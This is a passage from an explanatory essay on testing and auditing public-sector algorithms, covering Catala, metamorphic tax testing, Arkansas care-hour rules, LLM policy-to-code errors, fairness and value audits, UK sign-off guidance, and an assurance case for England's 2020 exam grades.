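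When a Catala program needs a value, it checks the exceptions first. It uses an exception if one applies and the general rule if none does. If two exceptions apply and the law gives neither priority, the program stops with an error. Suppose a benefit rule doubles the award for carers and halves it for people in hospital, without specifying which exception applies to a carer in hospital. An ordinary program would silently apply whichever line the programmer put first, whereas Catala's error alerts people to the conflict so that lawyers can resolve it.

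Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that the core steps that convert Catala code into an ordinary program are correct. The proof does not cover whether the code matches the law, which a lawyer still has to check by reading it. When they translated the rules for French family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation.

### What French programmers had to decide

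Merigoux and others had earlier reconstructed how France calculates income tax. The system, designed in 1990, had 80,000 lines of code in a language that only the tax authority used, plus 6,000 lines of hand-written C that changed tens of thousands of shared variables. Only the few experts who maintained it could audit it, so a taxpayer or member of parliament would have had to trust them on whether it followed the law.

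More than 5.5 million people receive French housing benefit, at a cost of about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (*Rules, Computation and Politics*) by Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022). The researchers could not see the official program, Cristal, so they wrote their own from the text of the law and took their questions to the ministry staff who draft it. They found that programmers translating the law into code make small choices that nobody else notices.

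Section 121 requires two years in the home, and Catala counts durations in days, so someone has to decide how many days two years is. If they choose 730, a person who moved in on 1 March 2023 and left on 28 February 2025 qualifies, because 2024 was a leap year, but the same person is a day short if the rule means two calendar years.

If a decision about rounding changed every French housing benefit payment by one euro a month, it would change total payments by about €66 million a year. Neither way of rounding is necessarily a bug, but a legislator or minister should probably make a choice of that size, and they can't if they don't know it exists. Rewriting the law as code is a good way to find such gaps in the law, because the program can't run until someone has filled them.

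### Comparing one taxpayer with another

Rewriting a whole tax code is slow, and most agencies already have software. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, 2022) tests existing programs instead. US tax software has no test oracle, because nobody has a complete specification of it or knows the correct tax for every possible person. But the law treats similar people similarly, so a metamorphic test can compare one taxpayer's result with another's.

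US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, so a blind taxpayer should not owe more than an otherwise identical taxpayer who is not blind. Tizpaz-Niari worked with legal and tax experts to draw relations like this from official tax forms and guidance, including the rules on credits for low earners, children and education.

The method then works as follows:

1. Generate a random taxpayer.
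2. Make a second taxpayer who differs only in the way the relation specifies.
3. Run the software on both and check whether the results compare as they should.
4. Repeat this many times, then use a decision tree to find what the failures have in common.

Applying the method to an open-source tax program revealed unreliable results when the final amount was close to zero. It also revealed that updated versions were missing eligibility conditions. Such conditions are easy to leave out during an update, and the omission is hard to notice because most taxpayers' results stay the same.

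### Three relations for home care

The same approach suits a rule like the one in Arkansas. Let $A(x)$ be the weekly hours awarded to a person with assessment $x$. A tester could begin with three relations:

1. **More need never means fewer hours.** If $x'$ is the same as $x$ except for greater need, then $A(x') \ge A(x)$.
2. **Every condition that is supposed to count does count.** For each such condition, adding it changes the award of at least one person.
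3. **Small changes have limited effects.** If $x'$ and $x$ differ by one point on one question, their awards differ by no more than $L$ hours.

De Liban said that catching pneumonia could lower a person's hours, because the algorithm would move them into a different group. Fries denied this. An invented rule shows how it could happen. People with a serious illness go into a clinical group and get 30 hours. Of the rest, those who need help with at least three daily tasks get 40 hours, and everyone else gets 20. If pneumonia counts as a serious illness, a person getting 40 hours who catches it drops to 30.

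| Tasks needing help | Without pneumonia | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 30 hours |

In the table, the first relation holds for the person who needs help with one task but fails for the person who needs help with four, so one test case isn't enough. The code may follow the rule perfectly, since the fault is in the rule. DHS could have run the test for all 8,000 people on the programme, worsening one of the 60 answers that counted by one step each time. A computer could do those roughly 480,000 calculations quickly, and the results would have settled the argument about pneumonia.

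The first relation would not have caught the actual diabetes error. If software leaves diabetes out, adding it to someone's record changes nothing, so their hours don't fall and the test passes. The second relation would have caught it if someone had listed diabetes among the conditions that were supposed to count.

The third relation concerns the groups. Changing one answer at a time can turn a 20-hour assessment into a 46-hour one, and at some point the hours must jump from one group's figure to another's. In Arkansas, a score of three instead of four on certain questions could reduce a person's hours by dozens a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on $L$, and a software tester cannot decide what $L$ should be.

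### Language models as translators

If a language model could turn policy into code reliably, an agency could test a rule while it was still a draft. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes an attempt in which models had to write the logic for tax cases, including some of the statutory rules, without worked examples. The larger models all solved at least 10% of the cases, and OpenAI's o3 did better this way than in any other setup. The researchers hope that models will eventually encode entire legal systems, but a minimum of 10% still allows for many errors.

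Results on simple rules are much better. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs. All five rules passed six hidden tests, two of them after a syntax correction. This is encouraging, but five runs don't prove much, since a model that failed three times in ten would still get all five right about one time in six. Even if a model gets each rule right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that a set of 64 rules has no mistakes is under 4%.

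Syntax errors are easy to catch because the program won't run. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of a January 2024 model on four statements of norms. The model produced code that ran for all four, but three of the programs that had seemed correct were wrong. One contained a check that could never fail. Another, about a satellite and the International Space Station, used a distance function that ignores height, so it treated a point 400 kilometres up as zero metres from the ground below it. Newer models should do better, as the researchers acknowledge, but these errors show why someone has to run test cases designed to distinguish a right reading of the rule from a wrong one.

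Larger error rates have been reported for a related task, translating old programs into newer languages. Many public bodies, including France's family benefits agency, depend on code in COBOL, a language from 1959. In *IRONPROOF* (2026), a language model translated 586 COBOL programs into Python, and a solver then searched for any input on which the two versions would give different results. The solver found such an input for 38 programs and could not verify another 28, for a total of 66 (11.3%).

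That average depends heavily on which programs are in the test. The model had no failures on artificial examples but failed on 20 of 25 programs written for businesses. Those 25 programs and two sets of programs written to test COBOL compilers make up 94 of the 586 programs but 54 of the 66 failures. A benefits agency's own code will probably look more like these harder programs than the artificial examples. The solver also treats the old program as correct, so a faithful translation keeps all the old bugs.

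Asking a model to check the code is a poor substitute for ordinary tools. In another experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, researchers planted structural faults in sets of rules, and conventional automatic checks found all of them. When the sets had 64 rules and the fault was a rule that could never apply, models that reviewed the code and prompts found it in only two or three cases out of ten.

Ambiguous policy is even harder. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) presents a system that converts policy documents into machine-readable rules, and its rules came close to those that people wrote. But vague or context-dependent passages could produce incomplete or wrong rules, and the model sometimes generated plausible rules that had no basis in the text. The French researchers found the same problem with human programmers, but an unsure programmer can ask the ministry. If a model fills the gap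 without flagging it, the resulting policy choice may be even harder to notice. Tests written by the same model will probably contain the same error and therefore pass.

### Who says what the rule should do?

A correct Catala version of the Arkansas rule would have counted cerebral palsy properly and still given everyone in a group the same hours. It would also have stopped if two paragraphs contradicted each other, but a consistent rule can still leave someone without enough help to get out of bed, and Robodebt's income averaging was consistent too. To find such faults, a tester needs a statement from outside the rule of what it ought to do, such as "catching pneumonia should never reduce a person's care".

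People who are not programmers or lawyers can often supply such statements. De Liban collected what he called "algorithmic absurdities" from clients after the cuts. In one case, an assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Each item can become a test, such as checking that losing a foot does not lower anyone's hours of care. Nurses who had spent years deciding how much care people needed could probably have written much of the list in 2015, before the algorithm replaced their judgment.

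## Statistical tests of what a model or rule favours

An agency with records on thousands of people can measure what its system favours overall: which outcome the scores predict best, whose gains get the most weight in the ranking, who loses out when money runs short, and who is refused because of one particular constraint. These tests are useful because often nobody can say in advance how a particular case should come out. A nurse can say that pneumonia should never reduce a person's hours of care, but one household's record does not show whether a cash programme should rank it 400th or 4,000th. The tests also work on a model fitted to past cases, which has no written rule to read.

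### Does the model predict the wrong thing?

A questionnaire meant to detect depression may mostly detect anxiety, because the two often occur together. Psychologists therefore ask whether a measure has discriminant validity, meaning that it does not capture something it isn't supposed to. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for models that output a probability.

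The tester has to name two kinds of outcome. A permissible proxy is a reasonable stand-in for what the model should predict. If a law school wants to predict success, the permissible proxies might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. An impermissible proxy is something the model has no business predicting, such as an applicant's gender or race. Any model will predict an impermissible proxy to some extent if it is correlated with success, so the test is relative. It asks whether the model predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one:

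$$E[L_{\tilde{Y}}] > E[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for every } j$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a penalty for a bad prediction, $\tilde{Y}$ is the impermissible proxy, and the $Y_j$ are the permissible ones. A common choice of $L$ is log loss, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gave probability $p$ to what happened. A forecast of 90% has a log loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Coston calls the condition above loss discriminance. Loss indiscriminance occurs when the model predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as it predicts one or more of the permissible proxies.

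The procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to calibrate the model's scores separately for each outcome.
2. On the remaining data, calculate each person's loss for each outcome.
3. If there is one permissible proxy, subtract its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss for each person, and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to judge whether the differences tend to be positive.
4. If there are several, rank the losses for each person from smallest to largest. Then compare the impermissible proxy's average rank with the averages that result from randomly shuffling the labels.

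Calibration is necessary because a score built to predict one outcome is on the wrong scale for another. A model that predicts above-median grades gives most people a probability near 50%. In Coston's data 93% of the law students are white, so those raw scores are poor estimates of the probability that a student is white, even if they contain a lot of information about race. Platt scaling, the method used here, fits a curve that converts each score into a probability of the new outcome.

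The test starts from the assumption that the model has the defect, and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. At the usual 5% level, a model with the defect should pass no more than about one time in twenty. A pass is therefore evidence that the model does not mainly predict the impermissible proxy. A failure may mean that it does, or only that the tester had too few records to tell, and Coston treats it as inconclusive. The 5% level does not mean that a model that fails is 95% certain to be defective.

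### Law school admissions and COMPAS

Coston trained a simple model to predict first-year grades from admissions test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed the test for gender, with a p-value of about 0, and failed it for race, with a p-value of about 1. Race was the best predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of the students. Two further models were trained by a method meant to remove information about race or gender. The one built to hide gender passed for gender, but the one built to hide race failed for race.

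The failure on race is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the gap in log loss would have appeared even if the scores were random numbers. Calibration would turn random scores into a forecast that every student is 93% likely to be white, with an average log loss of about 0.25, and 50% likely to have above-median grades, with a loss of 0.69. Race would then seem easier to predict by 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the real model.

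A check on family income shows the problem more clearly. About 8% of applicants were in the highest income category, and the model barely distinguished them from the rest. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random high-income applicant above a random other applicant, was 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. It still failed the test because its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases. The model could reach that figure by predicting "not in the top category" for everyone, since that was true of 92% of applicants.

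There are still good grounds for concern about race. AUC, which does not depend on how lopsided an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for final grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. The available dataset has lost some records, particularly those of non-white applicants, which may affect these figures. The gender result also looks sound, since gender and first-year grades both divide the students fairly evenly and the model's average loss was lower for grades. To check how much a failure means, a tester can rerun the whole procedure on random scores. If those fail too, the failure is little evidence against the model.

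The definition compares average losses, but the Wilcoxon test assesses the typical difference. The two agree reliably only when the differences are symmetric around their centre, and lopsided outcomes produce a few very large losses that make the differences far from symmetric.

Coston's second example is COMPAS, the US reoffending score. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. Age is a legitimate input to such a score, but a court would want to know whether the score measures any risk beyond youth. COMPAS failed on age, with a p-value of about 1. The p-value for race was 0.0255. Because there were two tests, the procedure used Holm's correction, which lowers the threshold to guard against false passes from repeated testing. The smaller p-value therefore had to be no more than 0.025, so COMPAS narrowly failed on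 race, although it would have passed if race had been the only test.

Even a clear pass would not have settled the most serious question about COMPAS, which is how well it predicts crime rather than arrests. The test takes the permissible proxy, here arrests, as given, so a model can pass if it predicts arrests very well but crimes rather badly. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police arrest people from some groups more readily than others. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts use the score to decide about them too.

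An agency therefore needs at least one outcome it trusts. For the UK's benefit advances model, the obvious impermissible proxy is honest error, but DWP would first have to separate honest errors from fraud in its records. When a model keeps failing the test despite plenty of data, Coston recommends reconsidering what it was built to predict and warns against adjusting it until it passes.

### Whose gains does a ranking value?

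*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) starts from a ranking that a programme has already produced and works out what somebody would have to value for that ranking to be the best one. This reverses the formula for spending a welfare budget, which starts from the benefits officials care about and looks for the best eligibility rule.

A programme that puts poor households first may do so because it values their welfare more, or because poor households gain more from the money. To separate the two, one has to know how much each household gains. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, the value of helping household $i$ is:

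$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\left(\sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + a\right)$$

$\Delta v_{ij}$ is how much the programme improves outcome $j$ for household $i$, for example its consumption or its children's health. The weight $b_j$ is the value of that outcome, $a$ is the value of receiving the benefit whatever it achieves, and $w(x_i)$ is the weight on a household with characteristics $x_i$.

Suppose, in an invented example with one outcome and $a$ set to zero, that one household would gain 300 pesos and a second would gain 200. If the programme gives them equal priority, then $300\,w_1 = 200\,w_2$, so it values a peso in the first household at two-thirds of a peso in the second. If the programme ranks the first household higher, $w_1$ must be more than two-thirds of $w_2$. But $w_1$ could still be lower than $w_2$, so a programme can rank a group first while valuing it less.

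A single comparison only sets a limit on the weights, but thousands narrow them down. The researchers first predict each household's gains, ideally from an experiment in which some households got the programme and others did not. They then search for the weights that make the observed ranking most probable. They treat the ranking as a series of draws, one household at a time from those not yet ranked, in which more valuable households are more likely to be drawn first but mistakes can happen. The method still works, with less precision, if only a list of who got the benefit survives.

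### The values implied by PROGRESA

PROGRESA, a Mexican programme launched in 1997, paid cash to poor households that met certain conditions. It reached 506 villages in stages, in randomised order, so researchers can estimate its effects. It ranked households by a poverty score with a rather opaque formula.

Indigenous households ranked about 60% higher on that score, which looks like favouritism. But they also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption. Once Björkegren and colleagues allowed for this, they found no extra weight on indigenous households, and if anything a lower one. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, sets out the estimates as a "value audit":

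| | Estimate | What the ranking implies |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.17 | No extra weight, perhaps slightly less |
| Income (log) | −0.19 | More weight on poorer households |
| Household size | 0.11 | More weight on larger households |
| Age of household head | −0.02 | Slightly less weight if the head is older |
| Household head is educated | −0.74 | Less weight if the head is educated |
| Consumption (log, per person) | 6.06 | Valued more than households value it |
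| Missed school days | −0.47 | Disliked more than households dislike them |
| Child's sick days | −0.05 | Disliked slightly more |

The numbers are in different units, so one can't conclude that education matters seven times as much as household size. The last three rows compare the programme's values with those behind families' own choices. If the programme simply deferred to families, these rows would show no difference, but the data are strong evidence against this.

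Officials could use such a table as a test by writing down their priorities before they see it. An official who had meant to favour indigenous families would learn that the score did not, although it ranked many of them near the top. Most people can't judge whether −0.17 is the right number, so it would help to present the weights as choices between two households, such as a poor one that would gain a little and a better-off one that would gain twice as much.

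In 2023 the researchers asked Mexican residents hypothetical questions of roughly this kind. Residents agreed with most of the implied values, including the extra emphasis on consumption, but they wanted to favour indigenous households. According to VoxDev, a redesign could correct this mismatch. The researchers also found that someone who cared only about schooling should put richer households first, while someone who cared only about consumption should put indigenous households first. Few officials would guess either result from the formula for a poverty score.

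VoxDev suggests auditing proposed policies too, and points out that campaigners can do this without the government's permission, for instance by bringing an audit of a planned vaccine allocation to a public hearing. They would need estimates of who gains, though, and a pilot is the best source. Occasionally no estimates are needed, as with the UK's liver score, which openly gives no value to years of life after the fifth.

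The results depend on the assumption that every household costs the same to help, and on how the researchers convert outcomes into welfare, for example by assuming that an extra peso matters less to someone who already has many. The researchers also need characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much the programme values it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a household ranks high because it gains more or because the programme values it more. Choosing these characteristics is partly an ethical judgement. The full method requires such characteristics, but Björkegren and colleagues also offer versions that do not.

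The audit also can't show what anyone intended. The estimates of who gained came from the programme's own rollout, so the officials who designed the score did not have them and can't have chosen these weights deliberately. If the programme had a goal that nobody measured, such as keeping families in their villages, the method would attribute its effect on the ranking to something else. The weights describe what a person would have to value to defend the ranking on the measured outcomes. Officials should therefore see them before a programme starts, when they can still say they value something else.

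### What happens when the budget shrinks?

An audit like PROGRESA's describes a programme at one size. If the budget falls, the mix of people who get help can change a great deal even if the ranking stays the same.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, study this with two groups that differ in average risk. Each person has a true risk $Z$, but the agency sees only a score:

$$Y = \rho Z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

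Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$ measures how faithfully the score reflects true risk, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). The agency helps everyone whose score is above a cutoff $t$, which rises as places become scarcer. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' average risks and $D$ is the ratio of their chances of selection, then for high cutoffs:

$$\ln D \approx t\,\rho\,\Delta + \text{constant}$$

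A tight budget therefore widens the gap in selection rates between the groups more when the score is accurate. A noisy score selects some people from the lower-risk group by chance, but an accurate score under a tight budget selects only the people at highest risk, among whom the higher-risk group is heavily over-represented.

Moon and colleagues simulated 20,000 people, split equally between two groups with average risks of 0.8 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. They then looked for the same pattern in two real datasets. The first covers 135,482 American breast cancer patients. The researchers trained a model, without using race, to predict which patients would die from the disease within five years. The second covers 583 families known to a child welfare agency in Toronto. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether each recorded progress towards the family's goals, and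 a family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no progress. The table shows how many people in each group would get help at four budget levels.

| Places for | Simulation: higher-risk / lower-risk group | Breast cancer: Black / white patients | Child welfare: inner / outer Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of people | 97.4% / 92.6% | 96.8% / 94.8% | 97.0% / 93.9% |
| 45% | 54.8% / 35.2% | 58.7% / 43.1% | 49.7% / 42.9% |
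| 25% | 32.9% / 17.1% | 37.3% / 23.3% | 32.6% / 21.5% |
| 5% | 7.4% / 2.6% | 8.8% / 4.5% | 9.1% / 3.2% |

When there are places for 5% of people, the favoured group's chance of getting one is nearly three times the other group's in the simulation and in Toronto, and about twice in the cancer data. The Toronto figure is based on only about 16 inner-city families and 13 others.

The pattern is real, but it is usually less extreme than the paper's language about exponential growth and near-total exclusion suggests. The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, but the cutoff rises slowly as places are cut. In the simulated population, cutting places from 5% to 1% raises the cutoff only from about 2.2 to 2.9, and the ratio from just under 3 to about 3.9.

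The measured disparity also depends on whether one counts the people who get help or those who are refused it. With places for 95% of the simulated population, 2.6% of the higher-risk group and 7.4% of the lower-risk group are refused. That is also a ratio of nearly three, so by this measure the disparity is largest when places are plentiful. The gap in percentage points is widest at intermediate capacity, at about 20 points, and falls to about 5 when only 5% get help. Moon and colleagues defend their ratio by arguing that every group's chances are small under rationing, so absolute gaps will always look small. That is a fair reason to report the ratio, but not to leave out the other measures.

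More importantly, the disparity may be justified. In the cancer data, 10.7% of Black patients died of the disease within five years, compared with 5.5% of white patients. Black patients were about twice as likely to die and, when 5% of patients could be selected, about twice as likely to be selected. If selection means faster treatment, equalising the selection rates would take places from patients in greater danger. The gap in Toronto is harder to interpret, because teams may write up their notes differently and a family may regard extra attention from a child welfare agency as a burden. Moon and colleagues say that their result holds whether the allocation helps or harms the people who receive it.

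The two real datasets support the claim about scarcity better than the claim about accuracy. The researchers varied accuracy by adding random noise to the existing risk scores. This shows that the gap shrinks when a score gets worse, as it must, but not that a better score would widen the gap. If the current score exaggerates the difference between two groups, a more accurate one would bring their chances closer together.

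If a large gap worries officials, Moon and colleagues suggest either creating more places or deliberately making the ranking less precise, for instance by holding a lottery among everyone above a certain score. The second option narrows the gap but selects people at lower average risk. In the simulated population, reducing $\rho$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ratio with places for 5% from nearly 3 to about 1.7. It also lowers the average true risk of the people selected from about 2.7 to 1.6, roughly halfway to the population average of 0.55.

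The method is still useful as a test, and it requires only an agency's current scores and group labels. The agency can count how many people in each group would be selected at several budgets and show officials the table before a budget cut. It can't tell from the table whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in need, so it also has to compare the scores with what later happened to people in each group.

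### Loosening one constraint at a time

Tightening a budget shows who loses. Loosening a constraint shows who is losing already, and the gain in the objective is its shadow price.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) considers an agency that wants to find the worst-off members of a population, such as the jobseekers most at risk of long-term unemployment, but can screen only a limited share of people. The paper compares the gain from screening more people with the gain from better predictions. The prediction-access ratio is the first gain divided by the second.

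Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of people, can screen 20%, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Under Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula, which assumes normally distributed outcomes and errors, the agency would find about 44% of the worst-off group. It would find 54% if the model explained 45% of the variation, or 69% if it kept the original model and screened 40% of people. The gain from extra screening is about 2.4 times the gain from the better model, so screening is better value unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much. The researchers found a similar advantage for screening in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers. Better prediction had the larger effect mainly when the model explained almost none or almost all of the variation.

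The calculation that produces these totals can also show officials which people a constraint affects, which the totals alone do not. The tester runs the system with and without the constraint, lists everyone whose result changes, and asks officials whether they intended each change.

In this invented example, a council has four supported flats and eight applicants. It wants to meet as much need as possible, but requires at least two flats to go to each of its two districts because that is how the flats were divided last year.

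| Applicant | District | Need score | With the district rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 95 | Flat | Flat |
| Ben | North | 90 | Flat | Flat |
| Cal | North | 80 | None | **Flat** |
| Eve | South | 70 | Flat | Flat |
| Fay | South | 45 | Flat | **None** |
| Dee | North | 40 | None | None |
| Gus | South | 35 | None | None |
| Hal | South | 20 | None | None |

The rule lowers the total need met from 335 to 300, so its shadow price is 35 points. Officials may find it easier to say whether they meant Fay to get a flat before Cal. They might say yes, perhaps because the south has no other housing for people like Fay. If their only reason is that last year's flats were split evenly, they will probably want to change the rule. They can also compare the rule with the limit on the number of flats. A fifth flat would go to Cal without taking Fay's and raise the total by 80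 points.

Testing constraints one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the council also requires at least two flats to go to parents of young children, and Eve and Fay are the only such parents. If the tester drops the district rule, the rule about parents still gives Fay her flat. If the tester drops the rule about parents, the district rule still gives it to her. Neither rule appears to change anything, so the tester would report both as harmless, even though together they keep Cal from getting a flat. With ten rules there are 1,024 combinations to try, which may be too many for a slow system. A quick check is to drop all the optional rules at once. If the results change then, but did not when the tester dropped each rule separately, some of the rules overlap.

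A real system could produce thousands of changes, too many for officials to read, so they could review the people who lose most and a random sample of the rest. Some constraints are hard to remove because the system relies on them for information. Ofqual's 2020 exam model, for example, could not have produced grades without schools' past results. Ofqual could have replaced those results with the teachers' grades it had received by June, adjusted to keep the same national totals, and then listed the students whose results differed most.

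This test measures all gains in the units of the objective, so it can make a rule look harmful when the rule corrects a fault in the objective. If caseworkers in the south score everyone 40 points too low, Fay's real need is 85 and she should come before Cal. The district rule then gives Fay the flat by accident, and dropping it would appear to improve the total while wrongly giving the flat to Cal. No one could detect this from the scores alone, but an official who knows the southern office might notice the error on seeing Fay's name.

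## Sign-off and assurance cases in government

A list of the people a constraint affects is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the constraint. In government that person is usually a minister or senior official, who seldom sees the calculation and relies on other people's account of it. A rail contract led the UK to produce detailed guidance on who should check a calculation and who should accept it.

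### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. On 3 October it cancelled the competition after discovering what its *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* calls "significant technical flaws". The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) lists inadequate quality assurance and unclear roles among the inquiry's findings.

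One flaw concerned a loan that each bidder's parent company had to promise, so that DfT would still get its money if fewer passengers travelled than expected. The tool that calculated the size of the loan contained significant errors. DfT had built it to inform internal discussions and, as the National Audit Office points out, did no extra quality assurance before using it on bidders. The resulting loans were much too small to keep the risk of default at DfT's target, according to the inquiry's findings quoted in ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector*.

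Theresa Villiers, the rail minister, approved the award of the West Coast rail franchise, but nobody had told her how officials at the Department for Transport (DfT) calculated the loan. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) reports that some officials hid their concerns from ministers and senior managers. The head of the Treasury then reviewed how departments check their models, and the government published the first edition of its guidance, the Aqua Book, in 2015. A DfT official later told a conference that the book stemmed from the franchise failure (TransportXtra, *Appraisal changes explained*).

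### Who accepts what

The current edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) defines four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it independently and the approver confirms that the checks were good enough. The earlier edition had no approver, according to Beeley's *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government*.

| Stage | Commissioner | Analyst | Assurer | Approver |
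|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Signs off the specification | Writes the specification | May check it | Confirms that plans for assurance are in place |
| Design | Signs off the design | Chooses the method and plans the tests | Reviews the plan | May check that staff followed procedure |
| Analysis | Reviews changes to the method | Runs the tests and records them | Reviews the tests and adds others | Follows progress |
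| Delivery | Confirms that the result is likely to meet the need | Describes its limits | Reports on the checks | Reviews the evidence and formally approves |

One person can hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. The UK Government's *Government Functional Standard GovS 010 Analysis*, which the book supports, sets the same expectations for all analysis done within government or on its behalf.

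The Aqua Book uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which an organisation can set aside if it explains why. At final sign-off, the approver *shall* be confident that the analysis meets its design requirements (verification), but only *should* challenge the analysts on whether it is fit for purpose (validation).

The book also blurs verification and validation. It defines verification as checking that an analysis satisfies its specification, but later gives "confirming that the analysis meets the specification" as an example of validation. An assurer who followed the second passage could count one check as both. The book lists tests of whether a model satisfies its constraints, which England's 2020 exam model would have done well on, but no test of whether a constraint should be there.

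The assumptions log gives better protection. It should record each assumption's effect on the result, its reliability and who signed it off. An obvious entry for the exam model would be that this year's students at a school will do about as well as the last three years' students. The book also tells analysts to explore the effect of using a proxy dataset and to reconsider using it if the uncertainty matters a lot. Anyone who did this for Robodebt would have had to measure how far averaged income differs from fortnightly income.

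The book does not require anyone to show the commissioner what will happen to a particular person. For complex analysis, it suggests that experts ideally test the planned method against independent reference cases, which comes close to this. But those cases would go to the experts, and the commissioner might still see only totals.

### Seeing what one is signing

Totals did not give ministers enough information to judge England's 2020 A level grades, which they abandoned within days of seeing individual results. In Australia, the brief that ministers signed for Robodebt did not mention income averaging. The person commissioning an algorithm therefore needs to see a few worked cases and any known conflicts between its aims, as well as the totals. For the A level grades, this information could have fitted on one page in July 2020.

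| What the minister would see | What a signature would accept |
|---|---|
| About 28% of grades will be A or A*, compared with 25% last year | The exam boards will lower roughly four in ten of the grades that teachers submitted |
| In a test on 2019 data, 61% of grades were exactly right, assuming perfect rankings | Around 280,000 grades will be wrong, and more if teachers' rankings are imperfect |
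| The best student in a class of 20, at a school with no recent A*s, may get an A however good her work is | Her school's record can outweigh her own ability, and an appeal won't help |
| The student ranked last in a class of 20 fails because one in twenty failed in earlier years | Some students will fail although their teachers expected them to pass |
| Very small classes keep their teachers' grades, which are usually generous | Two equally good students may get different grades because of class size |

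Somebody has to look for the awkward cases at the top and bottom of each ranking, just either side of a cutoff, and among people who differ sharply from the group the rule puts them in. Choosing the cases at random would not work well, because if a rule badly misjudges one person in a thousand, a sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including such a person.

A fair objection is that every rule disadvantages someone, and one student's sympathetic case can persuade a minister to replace a good rule with a worse one. This arguably happened in August 2020, when students at schools that predicted grades honestly lost out to students at schools that inflated them. The remedy is to show the minister how the same students, including one at a school that predicted carefully, would fare under the alternative rule.

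Conflicts between aims matter because an official can sign off a list of aims without accepting any trade-off between them. Ofqual's five aims were such a list, and so are the two aims of the UK's liver scheme. For the sign-off to be useful, the official would have to state which aim gives way, and roughly how far.

Some people who commission an algorithm would rather not know whether it departs from its purpose, which may be why the brief on the Robodebt pilot never reached the head of the department. The clearer roles that the Office for Statistics Regulation recommended after 2020 would settle who signs the assurance document, but someone also has to require that it be written.

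### An assurance case for an exam grade

Safety engineers have a more formal way to set out what a person accepts by signing. Since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people, operators of oil platforms in UK waters have had to write a safety case, an argument that the platform is acceptably safe. An assurance case applies the same idea to any property, such as fairness or accuracy. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two.

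A good case also records the doubts that could defeat the claim. Suppose the claim is that a lift can safely carry eight people, and the evidence is that it held a weight of 700 kilograms. The scales may have been wrong, making the evidence unreliable. The evidence may be sound but insufficient, because the weight hung still and a real lift jerks when it stops. There may also be evidence against the claim itself, such as an identical lift having fallen last year.

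Based on Ofqual's first aim, the claim for the 2020 exam model is that every calculated grade is the one the student would most likely have achieved. If we consider a class large enough for the model alone to decide the grades, and leave out the later national adjustment, the argument for this claim needs four steps.

| Step | Evidence for it | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts how many students in the class would get each grade | The back-test on 2019 results | 39% of grades were wrong even with the students in their true order |
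| Teachers rank students in the order the exam would have | Research showing that people compare students better than they grade them | Studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 with actual performance |
| Handing out the predicted grades in that order gives each student their most likely grade | None | This can fail even if the predictions are perfect |
| The exam boards calculate the grades correctly | Thorough checks of the output | Nothing serious |

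The back-test appears as evidence for the first step, but it is also the main evidence against that step. Ofqual ranked the 2019 students by their real marks, so a correct prediction for each class would have given nearly everyone the right grade. The 39% of grades that were wrong must therefore come almost entirely from wrong predictions about classes.

The third step is the one that breaks. Take again the ten students who each have a 10% chance of an A, 60% of a B and 30% of a C, for whom a perfect model predicts one A, six Bs and three Cs. The teachers have to rank the students anyway, so the order is arbitrary. The first student gets an A and the last three get Cs, although the most likely grade for all four is a B. On average, the number of students who get the grade they would have got in the exam is:

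$$1 \times 0.1 + 6 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.3 = 4.6$$

If everyone got a B, an average of six grades out of ten would be correct. Requiring a realistic spread of grades therefore lowers that average by 1.4 in this class, even though nobody has made a mistake. In a real class the students differ, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

The third step does work if the ranking is the order in which the students would have finished on the day. But no teacher can know who would have had a bad day, so the argument would have evidence only for a different kind of ranking.

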